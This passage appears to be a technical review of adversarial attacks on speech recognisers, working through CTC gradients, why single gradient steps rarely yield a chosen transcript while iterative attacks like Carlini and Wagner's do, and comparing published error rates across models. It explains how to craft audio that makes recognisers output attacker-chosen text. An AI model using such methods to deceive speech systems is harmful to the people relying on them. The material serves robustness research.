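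The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing every alignment by merging partial ones. Two partial alignments that reach the same point in the transcript at the same frame can continue in the same ways, so the algorithm needs only their total probability. Graves and colleagues add a blank at the start of the transcript, at the end and between every pair of characters, which gives 2U + 1 positions for a transcript of U characters. From one frame to the next, an alignment can stay where it is, move on one position, or skip a blank between two different characters.

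For "a" the positions are blank, a, blank. The forward pass fills in the total probability of reaching each position:

| | First blank | a | Last blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Frame 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | (0.3 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

A complete alignment ends on either the last character or the last blank, so the transcript's probability is 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63, as before. For the 15 characters, the table has 31 × 50 = 1,550 entries, and computing each one requires adding at most three numbers and multiplying once.

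The backward pass computes, for each position, the total probability of finishing the transcript from there. An alignment with "a" in frame 1 can finish with "a" or a blank, so its backward value is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. An alignment that starts with a blank can finish only with "a", so its backward value is 0.5. Multiplying the forward and backward values gives each group's contribution to the transcript's total probability of 0.63. Alignments with "a" in frame 1 contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and those with a blank there contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

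### The gradient at each frame

Dividing these contributions by the total gives the posterior share γₜ(k), the fraction of the transcript's probability that comes from alignments with symbol k in frame t. In frame 1, it is 0.48/0.63 = 0.762 for a, 0 for b and 0.238 for the blank.

The gradient follows directly from the shares. University of Illinois' *ECE 537 Fundamentals of Speech Processing Problem Set 8*, a university exercise, derives the derivative of the loss with respect to a probability yₜ(k) as −γₜ(k)/yₜ(k). The probabilities come from a softmax over the scores uₜ(k), and carrying the derivative back through the softmax cancels the division:

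∂J/∂uₜ(k) = yₜ(k) − γₜ(k)

This is the network's probability for the symbol minus its posterior share. For "a" in frame 1 it comes to

(0.6 − 0.762, 0.1 − 0, 0.3 − 0.238) = (−0.162, 0.1, 0.062).

Lowering the loss on "a" means raising the score for a and lowering the scores for b and the blank. The score for b should fall further than the blank's, because some alignments of "a" start with a blank but none contain a b.

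The transcript "ab" has only one alignment, "a b", so the posterior shares are 1 or 0, and the gradients are (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) in frame 1 and (0.5, −0.8, 0.3) in frame 2. With a single alignment, the CTC loss is a sum of ordinary classification losses, one for each frame, so these are the gradients an image classifier would have if the correct labels were a for frame 1 and b for frame 2.

Backpropagation carries these numbers back through the network and the features to the waveform. An attacker who wants the recognizer to output a particular sentence computes the shares for that sentence instead of the correct one.

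### From probabilities to text

To choose a transcript, greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and collapses the resulting sequence. In the example, it picks "a a" and outputs "a", which is also the most probable transcript.

Greedy decoding can go wrong, as Graves and colleagues point out, because the most probable alignment may not belong to the most probable transcript. Suppose that in each of two frames, "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank has a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing, which has a probability of 0.36, but the transcript "a" has three alignments with a total probability of 0.64.

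Beam search keeps a list of the most probable beginnings of a transcript. At each frame it extends every beginning by every symbol, adds together the probabilities of alignments that collapse to the same text, and discards all but the most probable candidates. For each beginning it tracks alignments that end in a blank separately from the others, because CTC merges repeated letters unless a blank separates them. Baidu's system kept between 1,000 and 8,000 candidates. A longer list makes the search less likely to discard the best transcript early, but takes more computation.

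Most systems add a language model, which scores how plausible a string of words is as English. Hannun and colleagues choose the text c that maximises

Q(c) = ln P(c|x) + α ln P_LM(c) + β · (number of words in c),

with α and β tuned on separate data. The network by itself transcribed one recording as "arther n tickets for the game", and the language model corrected it to "are there any tickets for the game". Adding a language model to the decoder reduced the word error rate of Mozilla's system from 16% to 6.5% on clean recordings of people reading aloud.

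An attacker who lowers the CTC loss therefore affects the output only indirectly. In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the loss on "a" is only 0.45 and no other transcript is as probable, yet a greedy decoder outputs nothing. Conversely, if the right symbol has a probability of 0.9 in each of 50 frames, that alignment has a probability of only about 0.5%, but a greedy decoder still selects it. A language model further weakens the link between the loss and the output. In the first example, a language model that rates "ab" ten times as likely as "a" would make the decoder choose "ab" (with α = 1 and β = 0), although the network gives "a" five times the probability.

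### A chosen transcript needs many frames at once

Graves and colleagues observed that trained CTC networks usually output a series of short spikes, one for each symbol, separated by blanks predicted with high confidence. If a second of speech contains 15 characters, an attacker who wants 15 different characters has to replace or move all 15 spikes and keep stray characters out of the remaining frames.

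This makes a targeted step harder even if the network is perfectly linear. Return to the two frames in which greedy decoding gives "a", and suppose the attacker wants "ab". Let one change to the waveform, of size s, add s to the score for b in both frames, since the frames depend on overlapping stretches of sound. The derivative of the loss on "ab" is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, so the gradient correctly tells the attacker to increase s. The output then depends on the size of the step:

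| Size of step s | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.92 | a | a | "a" |
| 0.92 to 1.79 | a | b | "ab" |
| Above 1.79 | b | b | "b" |

Every score here is an exactly linear function of the step s. Any step above 0.92 makes the transcript wrong, but only steps within a limited range produce the target transcript. A longer sentence adds more frames, each with its own range of acceptable steps, and a single step must fall within all of them. So the failure of a one-step targeted attack on speech does not by itself prove that the recogniser is far from linear.

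### The preferred alignment can change

CTC also adds a kind of curvature that ordinary classification doesn't have. The posterior shares in one frame depend on the probabilities in all the other frames, so the gradient in that frame can change direction even when the network's output for it stays the same.

Take the transcript "a" again, and let frame 2 have probabilities of 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.6 for the blank throughout. Only frame 1 changes:

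| Frame 1 (a, b, blank) | Leading alignment | Gradient in frame 2 (a, b, blank) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | – a | (−0.52, 0.10, 0.42) |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | a – | (−0.06, 0.10, −0.04) |

At first, the "a" most likely belongs in frame 2, so an attacker who wants the transcript "a" should sharply lower the blank's score there. Once "a" is likely in frame 1, a blank in frame 2 fits the transcript, so the derivative with respect to the blank's score changes sign and the attacker should raise that score slightly. An iterative attack would account for this change when it recomputes the derivative at its next step, while a single-step attack has to rely on the alignment that was most likely at the start.

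The idea that this slows down or defeats real attacks is an inference from the formula. Carlini and Wagner did not track how the preferred alignment moved as they altered their recordings. The closest observation comes from training, where the weights change instead of the input. Graves and colleagues plotted the gradient for one recording at several stages of training. At first it depended only on the target sequence, and later it concentrated around the places where the network had begun to predict symbols.

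The effect should be weakest where one alignment already has nearly all the probability. It disappears when a transcript has as many characters as there are frames, because then only one alignment exists. Carlini and Wagner also built an attack that fixes the alignment in advance and works on each frame separately. Comparing a single gradient step on that fixed alignment with one on the full CTC loss would measure how much the changing alignments matter.

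## Why one gradient step does not produce a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner's main result in their 2018 paper is that targeted attacks on speech recognition work. They report that the best earlier attack, Houdini, could only produce target phrases that sounded similar to the original. Their test of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes up less than a page and is easier to judge when compared with the attack that succeeded.

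### Thousands of steps

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, and chose 10 incorrect target transcripts at random for each. They excluded only targets that were impossible for a recording, such as a transcript with more characters than the recording has frames.

Ideally, the attack would find the quietest perturbation that makes the transcript equal the target. Gradient descent can't use that condition directly, because a transcript changes in jumps. They therefore minimised

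‖δ‖² + c · J(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ,

where J is the CTC loss on the target sentence t, the constant c sets how much that loss counts, and τ limits the relative distortion. The first term is a squared Euclidean length because a search that minimises the max norm tends to oscillate, as pushing down the largest change lets another take its place. Whenever the search found a solution, they lowered τ and continued until it found no more.

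The successful attack used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each input value, with a learning rate of 10 and up to 5,000 iterations. Adam's first step moves every value by about the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss, so it is practically an FGSM step of 10 units on the 16-bit scale. In a clip with a peak of 10,000, that change is 60 dB below the peak. The attack therefore starts much like the one that failed, but it can then adjust the perturbation thousands of times, using a new gradient each time.

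The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs, with a mean distortion of −31 dB and a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. At −15 dB, the peak of the perturbation is more than a sixth of the peak of the speech, so the paper's phrase "nearly inaudible" fits the average example better than the loudest ones. Computing one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when ten were computed at once.

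The CTC loss makes these perturbations louder than necessary. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but making the "A" more certain also lowers the CTC loss. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which starts from a successful example and fixes its most probable symbol in each frame as the alignment. The new loss for a frame is the amount by which the best competing symbol's score exceeds the target symbol's. Once the target symbol scores highest, the loss is zero and no longer drives further changes to that frame. They also gave each part of the sentence its own constant c, because a single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest character to produce.

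The second stage lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude, but the resulting examples are only guaranteed to work with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly.

### Two lines from the same recording

To test the linear explanation, Carlini and Wagner measured the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording. One line leads to an adversarial example that their iterative attack had found. The other follows the sign of the input gradient for the target sentence, as FGSM does.

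At first the loss falls faster in the sign direction than along the other line, but it soon levels off, while the other line eventually reaches the target. The transcript is correct only where the loss is below about 10, on a plot whose scale runs to 250.

A loss of 10 gives the target a probability of only 0.005%, but the right symbol is usually still the most probable one in every frame. This is because a three-second clip has 150 frames, and the loss spread over all of them amounts to an average factor of 0.94 per frame.

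The gradient is correct near the recording but stops being useful before the loss is low enough to produce the chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner conclude that relying on local linearity alone is "insufficient to construct targeted adversarial examples". They don't report how often the single step succeeded, how many recordings they tried or which values of ε they used.

The plot also compares the two directions at equal Euclidean distances, although FGSM is designed for a limit on the max norm. FGSM spreads its change evenly across the samples, whereas an optimised perturbation can be loud in a few places. The distance axis ends at 3,000. If the units are 16-bit, an FGSM step of that length changes each sample of a three-second clip by about 14. In a clip with a peak of 10,000, that is −57 dB, far quieter than the average successful attack at −31 dB. A larger step would probably not have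 helped, since the loss had already stopped falling, but the plot doesn't include the larger steps that a max-norm limit of −31 dB would allow.

### Pauses and long chains of LSTM steps

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the nonlinearity of the MFCC computation and to the many rounds of LSTMs. Both explanations are plausible.

MFCCs depend on the logarithm of the energy, so a linear approximation should be poor wherever the recording is quiet. In a clip with a peak of 10,000, a sign step at −31 dB changes every sample by 282. If the background noise in a pause has an amplitude of 50, the perturbation there has more than five times the amplitude of the original sound. The energy is then too far from its original value for the slope of the logarithm there to give a good estimate. An iterative attack can avoid this by changing the pauses less, but FGSM changes every sample by the same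 amount unless the derivative of the loss with respect to that sample is exactly zero.

The LSTM explanation is harder to reconcile with the 2014 paper, in which Goodfellow and colleagues counted LSTMs among the near-linear designs. Neither paper measured how linear an LSTM is. Both papers could be right, because small errors in each frame compound over a long recording, as in the earlier example of the gates.

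### Linear scores can also give a plateau

A loss can fall and then level off even when the network is linear. The softmax and the CTC sum make the loss a nonlinear function of the step, even if every score before them is an exactly linear function of it.

In the earlier two-frame example, the attacker wants "ab", the recogniser outputs "a", and a step of size s adds s to the score for b in both frames. The CTC loss on "ab" starts at 2.12. It falls to 1.43 at s = 1.79 and then rises, because the step has begun to turn the first frame into a b as well. At s = 4 the loss is 2.43, so a single large step makes it worse than at the start, even though every score is linear and moving in the gradient's direction lowers the loss at first.

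A steep fall in the loss that then flattens out is normal for linear scores. With a fixed alignment, such scores make the loss convex along any straight line, so its slope can only increase. (The full CTC loss can depart from this because the preferred alignment may change.) The plateau is therefore compatible with both linear and non-linear scores. Plotting the scores themselves along the sign direction would help to distinguish the two cases.

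Carlini and Wagner had already made a similar check on images in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). For the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they followed the target label's score along the straight line from each image to its adversarial copy. They called the score "mostly linear", and its correlation with position on the line was above 0.9.

That threshold is lenient. The curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line, although its slope rises from 0 to 2. The line also led to an example that an iterative attack had found, so we can't tell from the check whether the gradient at the original image points toward that example. Still, the check does test the scores, and the 2018 paper has no equivalent test for DeepSpeech.

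The 2016 paper also shows that the shape of a loss may be a poor guide to the shape of the scores. One of its loss functions had an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original images and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial examples, which is about 500,000 times larger. The softmax caused this change, while the target's score was mostly linear along the same kind of path.

### The same attack with a chosen image label

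Carlini and Wagner contrast their result for speech with FGSM's success on images, for which they cite the 2014 paper. But the error rates in that paper are for untargeted attacks. A fair comparison would use the rate at which a single step makes an image classifier output a label the attacker chose in advance.

The 2016 paper had answered this for Inception v3, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly:

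| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated small steps | 100% | 99% | 98% |

These rates favor the single step, because Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image and counted a failure only if none did. For 98% of the images, no step size worked with a random target. The search also explains why FGSM reaches 100% in the first column, compared with the 63–69% that Kurakin's group reported at fixed values of ε.

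Small changes were also enough to reach the target labels. The iterative attack reached a random label with an average max norm of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, and the least likely label with about 8 grey levels. Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack needed 1.5 grey levels for a random label.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found the same pattern in 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to much deeper designs. Their targeted FGSM attack, again with random targets, succeeded less than 3% of the time in every setting. Increasing ε made the targeted attack succeed less often and the untargeted attack succeed more often. Ten iterations were enough for a high targeted success rate on all 18 networks.

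Two papers by Kurakin and colleagues give little evidence about how often a single step produces a chosen label. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* introduces the attack on the least likely label only in an iterative form. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tests a one-step version, but reports how often the network still gave the correct label, not how often it gave the target. Accuracy under that attack was 27–31%, so at most about 73% of the images can have received the target label, and the real share could be close to zero.

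*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) offers a partial, geometric explanation of why fast gradient methods rarely find targeted examples. It examines flat slices through the space of images, each around one photograph, with the gradient direction of VGG-16, an ImageNet network, along one axis and a random perpendicular direction along the other. In each slice, 97.9% of the 1,000 labels never appeared, so an attacker who moves within it can reach only about 21 labels, however large the step. The explanation is only partial because the gradient for a particular target label points in a different direction from the one in the slice.

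With these results, the comparison between images and speech looks different:

| Goal and method | ImageNet classifiers | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong output, one step | Works | Works, but the paper gives no rate |
| Chosen output, one step | 0–3% | Not effective, but the paper gives no rate |
| Chosen output, many steps | 98–99% on Inception v3 | 100% |

The 2018 paper compares images in the first row with speech in the second. Within each row, images and speech behave much alike, so most of the contrast that Carlini and Wagner describe is between an untargeted and a targeted task, and their evidence doesn't establish that DeepSpeech is less linear than an image classifier.

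In the same 2016 paper that reports the 2% success rate, Carlini and Wagner wrote that the linearity hypothesis "appears to be true" for neural networks. If a failed one-step targeted attack refutes linearity for speech, it should have counted against linearity for images too.

Perhaps a single step should have been enough to produce the chosen label. Suppose a classifier has exactly linear scores, and the weights for its 1,000 labels are unrelated to one another. A sign step towards a target label matches the signs of that label's weights more often than not, so its effect on the target's score grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Its effect on an unrelated third label resembles random noise and grows only as the square root of that number. If the classifier had as many inputs as Inception v3 (299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203), the target would overtake every other label once ε was large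 enough, and the single step would almost never fail.

A single step toward a chosen label nearly always fails on real ImageNet networks, so they must be far from this picture. Labels such as two breeds of dog surely have related weights, which could let a third label win. But larger steps hit the target less often, which suggests that the gradient also changes along the way, as did the earlier comparison of one-step and iterative attacks. So the statement that "linearity does not hold" is reasonable if it means that the gradient at the original input can't guide a single step all the way to a chosen output. In that sense, it is also true of ImageNet classifiers.

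Carlini and Wagner call their evidence preliminary. In the slides for a talk about the paper, however, they say their key finding is that most results on images hold on audio "without (much) modification", and they present the switch to the CTC loss as the only change the attack really needed. That summary fits the last table better than the paper's sentence about linearity does.

### One label or fifteen characters

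Regardless of curvature, a chosen sentence requires many correct characters at once, while a chosen image label requires only one correct answer.

The number of possible answers matters even for images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten labels each, the 2016 paper's single step reached a random target label for 42% and 51% of the images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, it did so for 2%. When the target was the hardest of the nine wrong labels, the step succeeded for 0% of the images on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10. The data sets also differ in other ways, so the number of labels may not be the only reason for the gap between them and ImageNet.

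Suppose a single step on DeepSpeech got each character right 51% of the time, as often as the CIFAR-10 attack got its label right, and that the characters were independent. A 15-character sentence would then come out correctly with probability 0.51¹⁵, or about 1 in 24,000. Even at 90% per character, the attack would fail about four times out of five. The characters are not really independent, but the calculation shows how a method that works reasonably well on one label could appear useless on a sentence.

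A little random noise also makes a successful example lose its target transcript, even when the noise is too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording. This is partly because the method keeps shrinking the perturbation until it barely works. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived random noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. A single step that comes close to a successful perturbation will still usually produce the wrong text.

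Several experiments could separate the length of the target from the nonlinearity of the recogniser, and the 2018 paper contains none of them:

- **Short targets.** The attacker could aim for a transcript that differs from the original by one chosen letter, such as "test sentense", and then for two letters, three and so on. If one step often succeeds with one letter and rarely with ten, length explains much of the failure.
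- **No spectral front end.** The attacker could take the single step on the MFCCs instead of the waveform. The perturbation might not correspond to any real sound, but if the attack then worked, the front end would be the likely culprit.
- **No recurrence.** A recogniser with the same features and the same CTC loss, but with ordinary layers that each see a limited stretch of sound, would remove the long chain of LSTM steps.
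- **A single label.** A speech model that picks one of ten spoken commands has an MFCC front end in many designs but gives only one answer, like an image classifier.

The last comparison would most directly test whether audio itself is different. If a single gradient step reached a chosen command about as often as it reaches a chosen CIFAR-10 label, the front end could hardly be the main obstacle.

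### Sixteen thousand inputs a second

If the simplest form of the linear explanation applied to speech, audio should be easy to attack because each second contains 16,000 samples.

One observation in the 2018 paper seems consistent with this. Carlini and Wagner's recogniser was easier to make output a given sentence when the original recording was longer. Longer targets were harder, and each additional character required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, or 1.2% greater in amplitude. The two effects roughly cancelled, although the researchers could not establish this with statistical significance. They give no figure for how much easier the longer recordings were, so we cannot tell whether the gain was close to that expected from the number of inputs.

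"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" gives a different explanation from the linear one for why longer recordings are easier to attack. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier than any other target, and took a distortion below −45 dB. A longer recording contains more sounds, so an attacker can silence the ones that aren't needed and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. For example, to turn "without the dataset the article is useless" into "the data is useless", the attacker only has to silence "without", "set" and "the article". A short recording has fewer sounds to reuse, so the attacker has to create new ones.

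Randomly chosen targets rarely fit as neatly as this one, and Carlini and Wagner offer silencing as only part of the explanation. But two of their other results support silencing better than they support an explanation based on the number of inputs. They attacked five-second clips of classical music, which have 80,000 samples each but no speech to reuse. This took 20,000 iterations, and the mean distortion was −20 dB, more than three times the amplitude needed to attack speech. They also tried targets with 50 characters per second, the most that DeepSpeech can output, so that every frame had to produce a particular character. The mean distortion rose to −18 dB, ten times the amplitude of the −38 dB examples, which they made with a similar loss.

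The dimension argument is also weaker for speech because a longer clip has more outputs to control. Each extra second adds 16,000 samples and 50 frames, so the attacker has 320 samples per frame however long the clip is. Each frame's output depends on many more samples than that, but it shares them with neighbouring frames. An attacker has far more inputs per decision with the image classifier Inception v3, which has 268,203 input values and only one label to change.

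The extra frames give an untargeted attacker more opportunities, but they add work for a targeted attacker, who can offset some of it by silencing sounds. All of these distortion figures come from iterative attacks. The paper has no results on how the effect of a single step changes as clips get longer, which is the subject of the linear argument.

### Curvature in speech models

One could directly measure whether speech recognisers are more curved than image classifiers. There are several published measurements of local linearity or input curvature for image networks, but there seem to be none for speech recognisers, although a less prominent one may exist.

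Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues studied how the loss of image classifiers curves as the input changes (*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, 2018). They found that adversarial training greatly reduced this curvature. When they instead trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples, the networks were about as robust.

A more recent measurement uses the local linearity error, which Rocamora and colleagues defined. It takes two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ of the same image and a random mixing weight α between 0 and 1, and computes the average of

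|α J(x + η₁) + (1 − α) J(x + η₂) − J(x + αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂)|²

If the loss is linear near x, the loss at a mix of two perturbations equals the same mix of their losses, and the error is zero. For example, if the losses at the two points are 2.0 and 3.0 and the loss halfway between them is 2.6 instead of 2.5, the error is 0.1² = 0.01. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports this error for 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The error was about a hundred times smaller in two robust networks than in an ordinarily trained one.

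Anyone with DeepSpeech's weights could compute the same quantity from the CTC loss, without a successful attack. They would have to rescale the result before comparing it with the ImageNet figures, because the CTC loss adds up contributions from many frames and can exceed 200, and the error grows with the square of the loss. The result would also describe random directions, whereas the disagreement about speech concerns the direction of the gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that these two kinds of direction can differ considerably for image networks.

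A more direct test would measure how far the input can move along the sign of the gradient before the scores in each frame depart from their linear approximations. Repeating the test with the step applied to the MFCCs would separate the curvature of the front end from that of the network. One could then compare the distance at which the approximations become inaccurate with the −31 dB at which targeted examples typically exist.

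## Untargeted gradient attacks on speech recognisers

A single gradient step can easily ruin a transcript, though it usually can't produce a chosen sentence. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) applied the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to DeepSpeech 2, a successor to Baidu's Deep Speech that combines convolutional and recurrent layers with the CTC loss. With samples on a scale from −1 to 1, a step of ε = 0.001 raised its word error rate (WER) from 10.9% to 34.6%, and a step of 0.01 raised it to 77.9%. Iter, Huang and Jermann had used FGSM in 2017, before Carlini and Wagner's paper, against a recogniser that combined CTC with WaveNet, a convolutional network first designed to generate audio.

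Random noise of the same power does much less damage, so the direction of the perturbation matters far more than its power, as in the linear model. A sign step of 0.01 moves every sample by 0.01, so its average power equals that of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. When Żelasko and colleagues added such noise to the recordings while testing a defence, DeepSpeech 2's WER rose only to 20.9%.

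### Why any wrong transcript is easier

Suppose a three-second clip has 150 frames, and a step has a 1% chance of changing the most probable symbol in each frame, independently of the others. The symbol then changes in at least one frame in 78% of clips, whereas a targeted attack has to get all 150 frames right.

Some changes don't affect the output, because many alignments collapse to the same transcript. But if a stray letter replaces the blank in "c c – a t t", the word is misspelt, and a greedy decoder without a language model cannot correct it. If a space replaces the blank, the output is "c at", so one wrong frame causes two word errors, a substitution and an insertion.

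With many gradient steps, an untargeted attack loses much of its advantage over a targeted one, because the two need perturbations of about the same size. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, drove DeepSpeech 2 to a WER of 100% with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 25 dB. Carlini and Wagner's attack made the same recogniser output chosen sentences at 27 dB, a slightly quieter perturbation.

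Researchers disagree about whether an attack succeeds if it only causes a misspelling. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) count any incorrect transcript as a success. Hossen and Hei (2022) do the same in *aaeCAPTCHA*. This suits their purpose because they add adversarial perturbations to audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and treat a bot as having failed if it gets one word wrong.

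That standard makes attacks look stronger than they are. Hossen and Hei attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech, which made at least one error on 34% of the unaltered recordings, so those recordings would count as successes without any attack. Their weakest FGSM attack succeeded on 94.8% of recordings, but its WER was 55.7%. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues set a stricter test, under which the WER must reach 30% and rise by at least 20 percentage points. A single misspelled word in a nine-word clip would not count.

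### One step and many on the same recogniser

As with Inception v3, the gap between the error rates under FGSM and PGD roughly indicates how locally linear the recogniser is, and it can be measured without access to its internal scores.

Żelasko and colleagues compared FGSM with seven steps of PGD, each of size ε/5, on DeepSpeech 2 and on a Transformer that generates its transcript one piece at a time. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) used the same settings on a Conformer, a network that combines attention with convolutions. This Conformer takes log-mel features, which are MFCCs without the final cosine transform, and passes its probabilities for each frame to a separate decoder.

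Both groups computed their gradients for a random target phrase but judged the attacks by the damage to the correct transcript. Neither FGSM nor seven-step PGD came near the target phrase, against which the WER was close to 100% in the first paper and above 90% in the second. Carlini and Wagner left out figures of this kind in 2018. The figures confirm that one step fails, but they show that seven steps fail as well. On the Conformer, lowering the target WER to 41% took 500 steps at ε = 0.01.

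Hossen and Hei ran a truly untargeted comparison on Mozilla's DeepSpeech, using attacks that raise the CTC loss on the correct transcript. Their PGD results are averages over 81 combinations of step size and number of steps. More recent work has mostly dropped single-step attacks. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, ran 100 steps of PGD on two current recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 uses CTC on the raw waveform, while Whisper takes log-mel features and generates text piece by piece.

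The papers state their limits on the perturbation in different units. In Hossen and Hei's recordings, a sign step of 250 on the 16-bit scale, which is an ε of about 0.0076, has an average SNR of 17 dB. Multiplying ε by ten lowers the SNR by 20 dB, so in similar recordings an ε of 0.001 gives about 35 dB, 0.01 about 15 dB and 0.1 about −5 dB. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, put the threshold for acceptable noise near 20 dB and call 30 to 40 dB imperceptible. The table leaves out results at ε = 0.1, where the noise is louder than the speech. It gives WER in per cent, with the number of PGD steps in brackets.

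| Recogniser (input, training loss) | Source | Limit | Clean | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 (spectrogram, CTC) | Żelasko and colleagues | 0.001 | 10.9 | 34.6 | 46.4 (7) |
| DeepSpeech 2 | Żelasko and colleagues | 0.01 | 10.9 | 77.9 | 97.5 (7) |
| Transformer (spectral features, cross-entropy) | Żelasko and colleagues | 0.001 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 7.9 (7) |
| Transformer | Żelasko and colleagues | 0.01 | 4.4 | 65.3 | 22.6 (7) |
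| Transformer without label smoothing | Żelasko and colleagues | 0.001 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 11.5 (7) |
| Transformer without label smoothing | Żelasko and colleagues | 0.01 | 4.1 | 22.2 | 58.6 (7) |
| Conformer (log-mel, lattice-free MMI) | Joshi and colleagues | 0.001 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 25.9 (7) |
| Conformer | Joshi and colleagues | 0.01 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 63.6 (7), 97.8 (500) |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech (MFCC, CTC) | Hossen and Hei | 0.0076 | 6.6 | 55.7 | 111.8 (20–100) |
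| Mozilla DeepSpeech | Hossen and Hei | 0.012 | 6.6 | 67.6 | 112.2 (20–100) |
| DeepSpeech 2 | Olivier and Raj, 2021 | 25 dB | 8 | – | 100 (50) |
| Whisper base (log-mel, cross-entropy) | Prescott and colleagues | 0.001 | 5.3 | – | 38.5 (100) |
| Whisper base | Prescott and colleagues | 0.01 | 5.3 | – | 82.1 (100) |
| wav2vec 2.0 base (waveform, CTC) | Prescott and colleagues | 0.001 | 3.9 | – | 10.1 (100) |
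| wav2vec 2.0 base | Prescott and colleagues | 0.01 | 3.9 | – | 23.2 (100) |
| WavLM base (waveform, CTC) | Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues | 20 dB | 4 | – | 24 (300) |

The first eight rows can be compared with one another because both groups used the same 100 recordings, limits and method of choosing target phrases. The two rows for Mozilla's DeepSpeech can also be compared with each other, as can the four for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Comparisons between these three sets of rows are unreliable. For example, Prescott and colleagues first scaled every recording to a peak of 1, so their ε of 0.01 is quieter relative to the speech than the same ε elsewhere. *TransferBreaker* (2026) avoids this problem by holding every attack to 27 dB for each recording.

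On DeepSpeech 2, a single gradient step added two-thirds as many errors as PGD at ε = 0.001, and 84% as many at ε = 0.0001, where both attacks are weak. The share was 77% at ε = 0.01, but PGD had raised the WER to 97.5% by then and could add few more errors. The recogniser therefore seems to be fairly linear for small perturbations. On the Conformer, by contrast, a single step added about 43% as many errors as PGD at ε = 0.0001, but only 13% as many at 0.001 and 12% at 0.01.

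Mozilla's DeepSpeech, the recogniser for which Carlini and Wagner rejected linearity, falls in between. FGSM caused 47% of the additional errors at the lower limit in the table and 58% at the higher one. PGD at the lower limit still caused far more errors than FGSM at the higher one, with a perturbation almost 5 dB quieter. Even at equal ε, the PGD perturbation had slightly less power, because it changed some samples by less than the limit.

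### When more steps do less damage

Oddly, seven steps of PGD at ε = 0.01 gave the Transformer a WER of 22.6%, while a single step gave 65.3%. An iterative attack that is weaker than a single-step one is normally a sign of a faulty evaluation.

Żelasko and colleagues traced the effect to label smoothing, a common training technique that asks the network for a probability of, say, 90% on the correct symbol instead of 100%. When they retrained the Transformer without it, PGD became the stronger attack, at 58.6%, and the WER under FGSM fell to 22.2%. The architecture and the features were the same in both versions, so a change in the training targets was enough to reverse the order of the two attacks. (Their text also claims that the weakest PGD attack "completely breaks" DeepSpeech 2. Their own table gives 15.2% for it, hardly more than the 14.5% under FGSM.)

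The way the attack works may add to the effect in two ways that have little to do with whether the loss is linear. In PGD, a sample that moves up by ε/5 five times and then down twice ends at 0.6ε, whereas FGSM moves every sample by the full ε. A PGD attack that targets a particular phrase and only partly succeeds may also leave much of the original transcript intact, while a cruder step could easily break more words.

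Step size and step count matter less on some recognisers than on others. Across Hossen and Hei's 81 settings, the WER on Mozilla's DeepSpeech had a standard deviation of only two to three percentage points. On the Conformer, increasing the number of steps from seven to 500 raised the WER at ε = 0.01 from 63.6% to 97.8%. A single step did 12% as much damage as the seven-step attack, and under 8% as much as the 500-step attack.

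### Strong attacks and weak gradients

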